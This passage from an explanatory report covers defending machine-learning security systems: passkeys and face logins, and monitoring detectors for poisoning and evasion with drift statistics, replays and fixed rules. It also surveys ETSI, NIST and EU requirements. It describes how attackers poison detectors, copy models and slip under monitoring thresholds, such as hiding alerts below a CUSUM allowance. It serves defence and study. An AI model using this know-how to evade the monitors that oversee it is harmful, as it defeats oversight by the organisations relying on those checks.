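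Raff and colleagues mainly argue that a company can often lower p more cheaply by changing the system. It can require registration, add handwritten rules or retrain the model often enough that a prepared attack stops working. They apply this to eight published cases. In one, criminals in China used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face check and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues would have had each person register face to face and receive a cryptographic key, which a fake face can't replace.

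Parts of the paper's argument are weak. Its values for each kind of attack are based on judgment, and it puts the chance of poisoning near zero. That seems too low for detectors that keep a separate baseline for each computer, which are much easier to poison. The paper also argues that attackers are unlikely to steal a model when building one is easier, but an attacker may want a copy to practise evasion.

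Raff and colleagues name several exceptions to their argument. Governments face rivals with the resources to attack in many ways at once, and banks offer attackers large rewards. Companies that supply models to others can expose all their customers. Hardening also matters when users receive the model itself, as with Cylance's antivirus product, or when an intruder has stolen it. These exceptions cover many security products, since vendors supply models to thousands of customers and often install them on customers' computers. The argument fits better where an organisation runs its own model on its own servers. Even there, Raff and colleagues expect attacks on the model to eventually become the easiest route if the organisation improves only its other defences.

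### A face match beside a cryptographic key

Logins suit this approach because a strong control that involves no learning is already available. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that a user's device creates for one website. The website keeps the public key, and the device keeps the private one. At each login:

1. The website sends the device a random number.
2. The user unlocks the private key, often with a face or fingerprint.
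3. The device signs the number with the private key.
4. The website checks the signature with the public key.

The device chooses the key by the website's address, so an imitation website can't obtain a signature that works on the real one. A six-digit code lacks this protection because a user can type it into the imitation site, and the attacker can immediately enter it on the real one.

With passkeys, the face match only unlocks a key on one device. An attacker with a good face swap might otherwise try 1,000 of a bank's customers from a single computer, but with passkeys they would also need the 1,000 phones. NIST recommends comparing the faces on the phone itself, which also leaves the bank with no central matcher for an attacker to deceive on that scale. Its guidelines allow biometrics only together with a physical device, require a liveness check for faces and rule out voice matching.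 They also require an alternative that uses no biometrics, which helps people whose faces the matcher often rejects.

The key doesn't prevent every attack. Some passkeys sync to a user's other devices through an online account, so an attacker may be able to get the key by taking over that account. Malware on the phone might also act after the user has logged in. And the key shows only that the same device has returned, so it couldn't have stopped the fraud at ABN AMRO, where an impostor opened new accounts and would have received their keys.

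### Account recovery as the easiest way in

People lose phones, so websites need a way to let them back into their accounts. Requiring an attacker to pass two checks multiplies the protection, but an attacker who can choose between login and recovery will take the easier route. If 0.5% of attackers can get through the normal login and 5% can get through recovery, the account is only as safe as its recovery process. A bank that replaces a lost passkey on the basis of a selfie is again relying on the face model alone.

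Patel (2026) warns in the Microsoft blog post *Passkeys aren't the finish line* that criminals still exploit weak recovery and fallback methods. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a group researchers call Storm-2949 started a password reset on an employee's account, phoned the employee while posing as IT support and persuaded them to approve the reset. The group then removed the employee's login methods and registered its own device.

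Registration has a similar weakness. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment*, by Okta, which sells login services, describes callers who tell employees they need a new passkey. While the employee follows the steps on an imitation of Microsoft's website, the caller registers their own passkey on the employee's real account. The pretext is convincing because, since May 2026, Microsoft's customers have been able to send their staff genuine reminders to set up passkeys.

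NIST advises services to encourage each user to keep at least two separate means of logging in, so that losing one doesn't require account recovery. A user who loses a phone but has a second passkey on a security key can log in without calling the helpdesk. When a user does need recovery, the company can delay the new registration by a day and notify the devices already on the account. The delay gives the owner a chance to stop an impostor, but it also locks out an employee with a broken phone for a day.

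### Detectors that can raise an alarm but not cancel one

Letting either of two detectors raise an alarm is the network equivalent of requiring two proofs. Neither detector should be able to cancel the other's alarms, just as a language model that reads alerts should not be able to cancel them.

Using two detectors produces more false alarms. If each flags 0.1% of 999,900 harmless events, analysts could receive up to about 2,000 false alerts a day instead of 1,000. The learned model can still rank most alerts, as long as a few serious kinds, such as a new administrator account, go straight to a person.

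Responses need limits too. Disconnecting a computer without waiting for an analyst makes sense if the expected saving exceeds the expected disruption. If a wrong disconnection costs D and a correct one saves L compared with waiting, the alert must have a probability of being real above

D / (D + L)

If disconnecting a healthy laptop costs $500 in lost work and disconnecting an infected one immediately saves $2,000, the detector should act alone only on alerts with more than a 20% chance of being real. In the earlier example only 8% of alerts were real, so most would still need a person to review them. For a payroll server, where disconnection costs $100,000 if the server is healthy and saves $25,000 if it is infected, the threshold is 80%.

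These probabilities come from past alerts, so they may not hold when an attacker makes a healthy computer look infected. The company can also cap automatic disconnections, say at ten laptops an hour, which limits the cost of such false alarms to $5,000 an hour. Malware that spreads to 200 laptops in an hour would infect them faster than the capped system could disconnect them, so the system should alert someone who can lift the cap when it is reached.

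### Whether a failed model should block or admit

A system fails open if it lets people or traffic through when its model stops working, and fails closed if it blocks them. If a login system fails closed when its risk model is down for an hour, and a thousand employees who need to log in each lose an hour of work worth $50, the outage costs $50,000.

Failing open means accepting a password alone. If attackers try 1,000 stolen passwords a year, an average of about 0.11 attempts would fall within a one-hour outage. Even if every attempt succeeded and each break-in cost $100,000, the expected loss would be about $11,000. Failing open therefore seems much cheaper than failing closed when the outage is accidental. But an attacker who overloads the model on purpose can save 20 stolen passwords for that hour, and the loss could reach $2 million.

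A company should therefore fail open only where attackers can't cause the failure or gain much from it. Often it can limit access rather than allow or block everything. Employees with a passkey can still log in, because the key doesn't depend on the risk model. Other employees might be able to read email but not make payments until the model is working again.

Whether network traffic should fail open or closed depends on where the detector sits. If it only watches copies of the traffic, its failure blocks nothing, and the company can store the copies and score them later. An intruder gains some time, but their traffic is still examined. If the traffic has to pass through the detector, failing closed cuts the connection. A hospital might reasonably let traffic to its patient records continue and accept the risk, while a company that processes card payments might prefer to block it.

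A model can also fail on a single input. A malware scanner may run out of time on an enormous file, which an attacker can create on purpose. The scanner can fail closed with little disruption by holding that one file for an analyst and letting the others through. If thousands of files time out at once, holding them all would stop ordinary work, which the attacker may also have intended.

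## Watching the model's outputs for signs of manipulation

Limits on access reduce the damage a manipulated model can do, but the organisation still has to notice the manipulation. A detector may run as usual after an attacker has poisoned it or suppressed its alerts, and a day without alerts can mean either that nobody attacked or that the model missed every attack. Staff have to check the record of the model's decisions for signs of manipulation.

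### What to record

For each decision, the organisation should record:

- the input, or a fingerprint of it
- the score, and the threshold that applied
- the decision
- the version of the model and of the software that prepared its inputs
- the account, device and address behind the request
- any override, meaning a person's later reversal of the decision

Without the model's version number, nobody can tell whether a fall in scores came from a recent update. Overrides of the model's decisions matter because they are among the few cases where the organisation learns the right answer. In a March report based on workshops and 87 papers, NIST (2026) lists missing or delayed right answers among the main barriers to monitoring AI in use.

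Storing every face or email in full creates a target for thieves. A cryptographic fingerprint of each one takes little space but reveals only exact repeats. *Blacklight* (2020) instead computes a small set of codes for each image, and two nearly identical images share almost all of them. With 50 codes of 32 bytes each, a million inputs a day would need 1.6 gigabytes. Investigators can't reconstruct a face from the codes after a fraud, so a bank might also keep the full pictures for a month.

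The NCSC wants organisations to keep enough log data to investigate a compromise they discover late. An intruder who controls the model's server should therefore not be able to delete the log. In LiteLLM's October breach, the attacker deleted records on the compromised server. Few people should be able to read the log, because its contents would help an attacker copy the model.

### Signals and their innocent explanations

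| Signal | Possible attack | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The whole distribution of scores shifts | Poisoning, or a changed model file | A software update or a new office |
| Unusually many results lie just past the threshold | Someone is tuning inputs | A new phone camera lowers everyone's scores |
| Alerts fall while traffic rises | Evasion, poisoning or a silenced alarm | Staff corrected a rule that caused false alarms |
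| Many accounts match similar faces | One impostor has opened them all | Relatives, or a weak matcher |
| Near-identical inputs keep arriving | Someone is copying the model or searching for its threshold | A camera films the same empty corridor |

"Just past the threshold" means slightly above it for a login and slightly below it for a detector. In the earlier voice example, where clones score lower on average than genuine users, about 6.3% of the genuine logins accepted at a threshold of 60 score between 60 and 62, compared with 21.6% of the accepted clones. If clones make up 1% of accepted logins, the share of all accepted logins in that range rises only to 6.5%, which nobody would notice. The bank has a better chance of noticing if it looks separately at a riskier group, such as logins from new devices. If one in five accepted logins in that group is a clone, the share rises to 9.4%.

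To find near-identical inputs, *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed keeping a history of recent ones. The software converts each input x to a list of numbers e(x) and calculates its average distance from the k closest inputs in the history:

d = (1/k) Σ |e(x) − e(xᵢ)|

A small distance d between inputs suggests that someone is making slight changes to one input to see how the answer changes. The attacker who copied an email filter with 10,001 emails, each one word different from the first, would stand out. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that stills from a security camera would also stand out, that some published attacks get past Blacklight, and that attackers can spread their inputs over several accounts. Searching for similar inputs across all accounts deals with that last problem. Customers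 look much the same every morning, so a face login should flag only pictures that are more alike than two live ones would be.

### Measuring a shift in the scores

The population stability index (PSI), which lenders use to check credit scores, summarises how far a distribution has moved. The organisation divides the scores into bands and calculates

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

where p is a band's current share of the scores and q its share in a reference period. These are invented figures for a login risk model:

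| Score | Reference share q | Current share p | (p − q) ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 70% | 60% | 0.015 |
| 20–39 | 20% | 22% | 0.002 |
| 40–59 | 8% | 14% | 0.034 |
| 60–100 | 2% | 4% | 0.014 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.065 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) quotes a common rule of thumb that a population stability index below 0.1 shows no substantial change and an index of 0.25 or more shows a large one. Here the index stays below 0.1 even though the share of logins in the riskiest band has doubled.

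The index is nearly useless for detecting changes in rare events. If attackers hid all 90 malicious events that the earlier company's detector catches each day, alerts would fall from 1,090 to 1,000 among a million events. With one band for alerts and one for everything else, the PSI would be about 0.000008.

With small samples, the index has the opposite fault and raises false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records whose distribution never changed. At an alarm level of 0.2, the index raised false alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. Chance explains part of this. With ten equally full bands, a large reference sample and n new records, the index averages about 9/n even if nothing has changed, which is 0.18 for 50 records. Rare values add to the problem because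 one sparse band can dominate the total, and an empty one makes it infinite.

For small samples, Singh recommends the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test instead. But his comparison of the tests needs repeating, because he writes that a correction reduces false alarms, while his tables list the same counts with and without it. In any case, a company should not calculate the PSI for single accounts with a few logins each.

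Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each day has a 79% chance of at least one in a 30-day month (1 − 0.95^30). *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) criticises the repeated use of one-off tests for this reason, and adds that many real shifts in the data don't harm a model's performance.

Some harmful changes don't affect the model's scores. According to *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), the meaning of data can change while its distribution stays the same. If attackers switch to a technique that looks exactly like ordinary file copying, no measure of the scores will reveal the switch.

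### Counting the alerts that don't arrive

A cumulative-sum test adds up small shortfalls until they are too large to ignore. Take a smaller company whose detector usually raises 100 alerts a day. Each day, staff count the alerts, x, and update a running total S that starts at 0:

S = max(0, S + 100 − x − 5)

They investigate if S exceeds 50. The 5 allows for ordinary variation, and the maximum keeps S from going below zero, so a busy week can't offset a quiet one that follows.

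| Alerts a day after a fall | Added to S each day | Day of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 25 | 3 |
| 85 | 10 | 6 |
| 90 | 5 | 11 |
| 94 | 1 | 51 |
| 95 | 0 | Never |

If 8 of the 100 alerts are real, as in the earlier example, an attacker could hide 5 of those 8 every day without causing a warning.

Removing the allowance would cause too many false warnings. If the daily count varies at random with a standard deviation of 10, S passes 50 by chance about once in 940 days with the allowance and about once in 38 without it. Because of the same variation, a lasting fall to 95 on a real network would trigger the test after about 38 days on average. JMP's *Overview of the CUSUM Control Chart Platform*, part of a statistics program's manual, tells users to decide first on the smallest change they consider important. For a security team, that means deciding how many missing alerts it can tolerate.

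The test should also allow for changes in traffic. If traffic grows by 20% and the number of alerts stays at 100, the team should use 120 as the expected number instead of 100. S then grows by 15 a day and passes 50 on the fourth day, even though the number of alerts hasn't fallen.

### Why the reference has to stay fixed

An attacker can also reduce the alert count very gradually, say by 0.1 a day. With a fixed reference of 100, S starts to grow only after 50 days, and the warning comes on day 82, when the count is about 92.

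Now suppose the software updates the reference each day to the average of the previous 30 days. The count then stays only about 1.5 below the reference, which is less than the allowance, so S stays at zero. After a year the detector raises 63 or 64 alerts a day, and the test has never given a warning.

The same thing happens when a company retrains a detector on recent traffic and recalculates the reference from the new version's scores. If an intruder has been slowly poisoning the data, the model and its reference shift together. Someone should have to approve each new reference, separately from the decision to retrain. The NCSC suggests having a person check a retrained model if it diverges by a set amount from the original or from the previous update. The comparison with the original matters more for slow attacks, since each update may differ only slightly from the last.

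A fixed reference isn't sufficient either. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) proved in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that the usual ways of comparing new data with old data each miss certain patterns of change, even with unlimited data. This holds whether the reference is fixed, growing or moving, and their experiments matched the theory in all but one case. A combination of methods misses only the changes that all of them miss, so a company can catch more changes by comparing this week with both last week and an approved week from last year. Missing some changes can also be useful. On a water network, comparing whole weeks hid the normal difference between weekdays and weekends, so the leak was the main change still visible.

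### Replayed attacks, an older model and a second look

Every day, the company sends recorded attacks through the live detector and checks that the alerts reach the analysts' queue. Unlike with ordinary traffic, staff know the right answer beforehand, so a missing alert reveals a fault. A test before release examines only the model, whereas the daily replay also reveals a raised threshold, a broken feature calculation or an alarm that an intruder has switched off.

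A model that doesn't learn in use should give the same recording the same score every day. If even one of the 200 scores changes, the model or the software around it has changed. For a detector that keeps relearning, the company should allow for some variation, and can use the cumulative-sum test to track how many of the 200 recordings it catches. Replaying the recordings can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger isn't among them. An intruder who has taken over the detector could also make it recognise the recordings and raise alarms only for them, so the company should vary their timing and addresses.

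A frozen reference model is an old version that the company stops training but keeps running in the background. In the earlier example of the moving centre, a frozen copy would have flagged all but the first of the attacker's 2,000 points, while the detector accepted every one. The important disagreements are therefore events that the old model flags and the current one accepts.

Legitimate changes in activity also cause such disagreements, and they cause more as the frozen model ages. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) describes an enterprise network in which 1,357 of 42,875 sampled flows, about 3%, had shifted from one month to the next. If the frozen model disagreed with the current one on 3% of a million daily events, staff would have 30,000 to review and could check only a sample. Comparing the two versions also misses any attack that fools both.

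Finally, staff can check a random sample of what the model accepted. If one accepted bank application in 1,000 is fraudulent and staff review 100 a day, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one fraudulent application within 30 days (1 − 0.999^3000). This assumes they recognise the fraud, but they might miss a good blend of two faces.

Random sampling finds too few of the malicious network events that a detector misses. The detector in the earlier example misses 10 among about a million events, so staff reviewing 100 random events a day would find one about every three years. They should spend most of their time on events just below the threshold and on those where the detector and the frozen model disagree. They should still review a small random share, because an attacker who learns how the company chooses the other events can avoid having theirs chosen.

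### Telling an attack from innocent change

All these measures detect change, but there is little evidence on how well they separate an attack from innocent change in security data. *CAShift* (Yu, 2025), a test collection for detectors that read cloud logs, includes three ordinary causes of change that a busy IT department may produce in a single month: new applications, new versions and a new system architecture.

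The most direct test gave discouraging results. *Online AutoML* (2026) poisoned models that learn continuously from the traffic of connected devices, and monitored them with EDDM, a drift detector that measures how far apart a model's errors are. Only a very small share of its alarms coincided with the poisoning, and the paper warns against treating an alarm as proof of an attack.

Other studies test something easier. In *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, the monitor had to find traffic that had changed, but not decide whether an attacker had changed it. It found 84% of drifted traffic in one scenario and 82% in another, on average across classes. Its precision, the share of its findings that were right, averaged 50% and 82%. *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 92% detection of simulated drift, with false alarms in about 1% of cases.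 Three of its four measures missed one kind of drift almost entirely, while the fourth caught it about 71% of the time, which is a good reason to use more than one measure.

*Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) describes a monitor for systems that detect cloned voices. It sends any recording unlike the training data to a person, without trying to determine why the recording differs. The researchers set the threshold so that 95% of the training recordings would count as familiar. If the monitor also flagged 5% of a bank's genuine calls, 10,000 such calls a day would produce 500 reviews, and calls from new kinds of phone could add more.

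*USAD* (2026) reported much better results on photographs, detecting over 99% of batches of deliberately altered images while flagging 1% of batches that differed for harmless reasons. But an impostor sends a bank one altered picture among thousands of genuine ones, and a harmless change on a company network can be much larger than the one in this test.

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) is the study closest to login security. It simulated attackers who first probe a classifier and then send inputs that it confidently misjudges. The simulations included no innocent changes in the data. One dataset contained mouse movements, which a website can use to tell people from bots, and another contained phishing pages. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy over the whole stream, half of which was malicious.

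| Monitoring method | Records people had to label | Mouse movements | Phishing pages | Attack noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 74.3% | 68.9% | No |
| Watching for uncertain decisions | 0% | 73.9% | 68.5% | No |
| Comparing with a hidden second model | 2.5% | 96.5% | 91.3% | Yes |
| Checking every decision against the right answer | 100% | 97.7% | 93.8% | Yes |

The second method relies on the same idea as counting results just past the threshold, and it missed the attacks on all four datasets in the study. The simulated attackers had discarded any input that seemed close to the boundary. An impatient attacker may not do this, so results just past the threshold are still worth watching, but their absence is only weak evidence that no attack is taking place.

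The hidden model worked because the researchers had split the features in two and given the main model only one half, so attackers could learn nothing about the other half by probing the main model. When the attack began, the two models started to disagree. However, the researchers designed both the attack and the defence. Splitting the features this way also leaves a company's main model with fewer features to use.

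### Attacks on the monitor itself

The hidden model that checks the detector is also a learned model, so an attacker who can deceive the detector may be able to deceive the hidden model too. A third model to check the second would have the same problem.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested attacks on a malware classifier paired with a learned monitor that flags unfamiliar files. Staff would examine the 500 files the monitor ranked as most unfamiliar, about 8% of the 6,212 Windows files in one dataset. The simulated attacker knew a tenth of the training data and had to get a malicious file past both the classifier and the monitor.

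Against the classifier alone, attacks that made the largest changes succeeded nearly every time. With a monitor called CADE added, the success rate could fall as the changes grew, because a heavily altered file no longer resembled anything in the training data. Attackers had to keep their changes within a narrower range, though many attacks still worked. On the Windows files, a monitor built on the classifier's own internal calculations was much easier to evade than one built on a separately trained network.

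Attackers can also exploit the monitoring itself. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes attackers who inject data to cause false drift alarms or to slow a model's adaptation to a real change. If each drift alarm starts automatic retraining, the attacker can choose when the model retrains and supply the data it learns from. If the company instead restores an older version, the attacker can choose which weaknesses return. A person should therefore review each drift alarm before the model is retrained or rolled back.

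### Simple rules and data from elsewhere

The chain of models can end with a fixed rule instead of another trained model. The NCSC suggests placing such rules outside the model, for instance as plain if-then statements. An attacker can't poison the cumulative-sum formula, and a new employee can read it in a minute. An attacker can still evade it, as in the example of hiding five alerts a day, but the company knows exactly how much the rule lets through and can cover that gap another way.

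A rule also needs data that the attacker doesn't control. If the detector reports its own alert count and traffic volume, an intruder who has taken it over can falsify both.

| Rule | Where the data comes from |
|---|---|
| Warn if traffic rises and alerts fall | The routers' own count of connections |
| Warn if yesterday's replayed attacks are missing from the analysts' queue | The replay schedule |
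| Warn if fraud complaints rise but blocked logins don't | Customers |
| Warn if the model file's fingerprint isn't on the approved list | The record of releases |

To defeat all four sources of evidence, an attacker would have to interfere with the routers, the replay system, the release record and the customers. Each source has faults. For example, complaints arrive weeks late, and a router counts connections but doesn't inspect their contents. The rules also have to run on a separate system with separate administrators, or an attacker could defeat all these checks with one stolen password.

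The company can test the monitoring just as it tests the model. Once a quarter, a manager can have someone silence the detector's alarms for an agreed period, without telling the analysts, while a second team watches the network. If nobody has asked about the missing alerts by the next morning, the company has found a fault in its monitoring with little harm done.

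## What standards, agencies and laws require

Official documents recommend most of the safeguards described so far, but few organisations have to follow them. Standards bodies and security agencies mostly publish advice, which is voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires it. The European Union has more binding rules, but most face logins and intrusion detectors fall outside the strictest part of its AI Act.

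### ETSI's European standard

The main European standard, EN 304 223, grew out of British advice. In November 2023 the British and US cybersecurity agencies, the NCSC and CISA, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. In January 2025 the British government built on them in a voluntary code of practice with 13 principles. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, turned the code into a technical specification that April and into the full European standard in December.

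ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out principles on matters from staff training to the disposal of old data and models. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards, but companies can choose whether to follow it.

The standard divides duties between developers, who create or adapt a model, and system operators, who run it. A company that trains its own intrusion detector has both sets of duties. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. This difference is important for monitoring.

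| Subject | Requirements ("shall") | Recommendations ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Follow secure software supply chain processes (5.2.3-1); re-run evaluations on released models before using them (5.2.3-3) | Ensure that outside providers follow the standard (5.1.2-7) |
| Testing | Test the system before deployment (5.2.5-2) | Use independent security testers (5.2.5-2.1); test again after a major update (5.4.1-2) |
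| Access | Give the AI system only the permissions it needs (5.1.2-6); protect any interface offered to outside customers (5.2.2-2) | Check that outputs don't help users reverse-engineer the model (5.2.5-4) |
| Monitoring | Log system and user actions (5.4.2-1) | Analyse the logs for anomalies, drift and poisoning (5.4.2-2); track performance over time (5.4.2-4) |
| Recovery | Create, test and maintain a recovery plan (5.2.2-5) | Be able to restore a known good state (5.2.1-3.1) |

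A company could therefore meet the logging requirement with records that nobody opens. If an intruder slowly poisoned the company's detector, the evidence might sit in the logs for a year without the company breaching the standard's mandatory monitoring rule.

The supply chain rules are stricter. Provision 5.2.3-3 requires a bank that buys a face matcher to repeat the evaluation, so the bank can't rely on the vendor's test results alone. An operator may use a poorly documented model if it justifies the choice in writing, for instance because no other supplier exists (5.2.3-2), but it must then assess the risk and put other protections in place.

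ETSI suggests limiting the rate of queries as one way to protect an interface. That provision applies to developers who offer the interface to customers or collaborators, so it doesn't clearly cover a company's own public login page. A more general provision (5.2.2-1) requires suitable access controls for models, data and training systems.

ETSI's provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks, but ETSI doesn't define how often an attack may succeed. ETSI also acknowledges that AI systems remain riskier than other software even with controls in place (5.1.3-4). A separate ETSI document, TS 104 216, covers how to assess whether a system conforms.

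### NIST's unfinished profile

NIST is preparing advice that deals directly with AI in cyber defence. It published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), on 16 December 2025. It accepted comments until 30 January 2026 and held working sessions in April and May. NIST now calls the project the Cyber SI Profile, in line with the executive order that replaced "AI" with "SI". Its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

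The draft takes the outcomes listed in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing security risks, and adds advice in three columns. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI for defence, and "Thwart" covers countering attacks that use AI. Each entry has a proposed priority from 1 to 3, with 1 the most urgent.

An organisation with a learned detector needs both the Secure and the Defend columns, because the detector is a system to protect as well as a tool for protection. For logs (outcome PR.PS-04), the Secure column recommends recording detection thresholds, while the Defend column recommends recording requests and responses and considering protection against tampering. The Defend column also contains advice on several safeguards from earlier sections:

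- Block a deployment if safety or quality drops (PR.PS-06, priority 2).
- Switch automatically to a trusted model version during an adverse event (PR.IR-03, priority 1).
- Require human approval or a policy check before AI changes the network (PR.IR-01, priority 2).
- Decide in advance what will trigger a rollback (RS.MA-05, priority 2).
- Analyse high rates of human overrides and frequent drift alerts (ID.IM-03, priority 3).

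The low priority for overrides resembles ETSI's treatment of logs. Both bodies push organisations more to collect records than to learn from them, although the draft gives continuous monitoring a priority of 1.

Some of the monitoring advice would miss the attacks that matter most for detectors. Under DE.CM-09, the Defend column suggests watching AI systems for unexpected file writes, calls to other software or newly created programs. This could expose an AI agent that an attacker had tricked into running code. A poisoned detector only stops raising certain alarms, so these checks would not catch it. The Secure column mentions monitoring inputs and outputs, but only as something organisations may do.

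The draft recommends human review in several places but doesn't mention it for automatic switching, even though an attacker who triggers a switch to an older version brings back that version's weaknesses.

The profile is voluntary, but Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could come to use it as a benchmark for "reasonable" security. A court would probably give more weight to a final version than to a draft that NIST is still revising.

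### NIST's control overlays

US federal agencies already have to apply SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. NIST is planning overlays that adapt those controls to AI systems. It renamed the overlays in October 2026, when the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only a concept paper and an annotated outline.

The outline, which NIST (2026) issued in January, covers predictive AI, the type that includes most matchers and detectors. NIST had planned a full draft by the third quarter of its fiscal year, which ended in June, and final versions of the whole series in 2027. Three of the sample controls bear directly on security models:

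- Under SA-15(01), organisations would not deploy a model that fails their own quality measures.
- Under AC-06, they would consider separate identities for the training process, the running model and the monitoring software.
- Under SI-04(02), automated tools would identify attempts at poisoning and evasion and notify staff.

Current tools may not be able to meet the last control, because there is little evidence that drift monitors can tell an attack from a legitimate change.

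The outline's two examples are a model that predicts when equipment will fail and a model that screens job applicants. Neither concerns security, but each partly resembles a security system. The maintenance model processes a stream of machine data, as an intrusion detector does, and the hiring model accepts input from strangers, as a login does. A security team would have to adapt the advice on its own, and NIST allows organisations to use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like.

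### Joint advice on deployment and data

The US National Security Agency published two shorter sets of advice with CISA, the FBI and agencies from allied countries. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024) is for organisations that run a model someone else built, as most buyers of security products do. The agencies recommend checking the model's integrity before use, testing it after any modification, restricting access by role, and logging inputs, outputs and errors with automatic alerts.

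*AI Data Security* (May 2025) covers the data supply chain, maliciously altered data and drift. It recommends provenance records, cryptographic fingerprints, digital signatures and regular checks for drift.

Both documents are voluntary. They are useful mainly as checklists, because they describe good practice without stating what result is good enough.

### Error rates and fake faces in US identity rules

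NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, SP 800-63-4 (2025), are more exact. They apply to the online services of US federal agencies, and private companies can choose to adopt them. They limit login attempts, ban voice matching and require biometric matchers to have a false match rate of no more than one in 10,000. They also recommend a limit on false rejections.

The required rate applies to "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own face or finger without trying to imitate anyone. It doesn't cover masks or other fakes, so NIST has separate requirements for these presentation attacks, including a limit on how often they may succeed in tests.

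The guidelines also cover injection attacks on remote identity proofing. The service must use technical checks, such as looking for virtual cameras, to make it more likely that a genuine sensor produced the picture. It must also examine the submitted media for signs of forgery. These rules address the methods used in the Dutch bank fraud, although a Dutch bank is not required to follow them. NIST sets a numerical limit for successful presentation attacks but not for successful injection attacks.

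The guidelines also require an organisation that uses machine learning in an identity service to document this use and tell the organisations that rely on the service. It must describe how it trained the models, what data it used, how often it updates them and how they performed in tests. It must also assess the risks with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A government agency that buys identity checks could use this information to check whether two of its suppliers trained their models on the same data.

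### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, with fines for breaches. Under Article 15, providers must design high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use. The main duties are:

- Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions (15(3)).
- Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Those that keep learning must limit the risk that biased outputs distort their later training (15(4)).
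- Systems must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance (15(5)).

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. It describes attacks on models more directly than any other law discussed here, but it doesn't specify how much protection is required.

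These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

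Most AI models used in authentication and network monitoring are not on the EU AI Act's Annex III list of high-risk systems. Point 1 of the list covers remote biometric identification but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so a normal face login is not high-risk. A door camera that compares everyone who passes with all staff templates could count as remote identification, and so fall under Article 15, if it identifies people who take no active part.

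Point 2 covers safety components of critical infrastructure. Under Recital 55, these should not include components used solely for cybersecurity, such as a power company's intrusion detector. Recital 54 similarly keeps biometric systems used solely for cybersecurity out of the high-risk group. Recitals guide courts in reading a law but don't have the force of its articles.

Point 4 covers systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. Security software could therefore become high-risk if a company also used its login and network data to judge employees' performance.

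A company can't assume that following ETSI's standard satisfies Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The European Commission asked two other standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards that support the Act. Once the Commission accepts those standards, a company that follows them would be legally presumed to comply with the requirements they cover.

### Other European laws

Security products that Article 15 does not cover can still fall under other laws. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of EU training material on AI and data protection, lists three of them alongside the AI Act.

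Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that process personal data, which includes faces, voices and login habits, to apply security appropriate to the risk. It also calls for regular testing of security measures. The NIS2 Directive requires member states to impose security duties on organisations in important sectors, such as energy and health.

The Cyber Resilience Act may matter most to vendors, because it covers digital products sold in the EU. Its list of important products includes biometric readers, malware scanners and intrusion detection systems. Intrusion detection systems fall in the stricter of two classes, which generally requires an outside assessor. The main duties are due to apply from December 2027. They include protecting products against unauthorised access and limiting their attack surface, but they contain no test of how well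 a model resists deceptive inputs. The Act doesn't cover a detector that a company builds only for its own network, because the company isn't selling it.

### How the documents compare

| Document | Status | Validation | Access control | Output monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI, EN 304 223 | Voluntary European standard | Tests before deployment | Least privilege; protected interfaces | Logs required, analysis recommended |
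| Secure development guidelines, 2023 | Voluntary | Tests before release | Protection of models and infrastructure | Recommended for inputs and outputs |
| NIST Cyber SI Profile | Preliminary draft | Release gates | Separate identities for AI systems | Anomalies, overrides and drift |
| NIST control overlays | Outline | Organisation's own quality measures | Least privilege for people and software | Automated detection of attacks |
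| *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, 2024 | Voluntary | Integrity checks; tests after changes | Access by role | Logs and automatic alerts |
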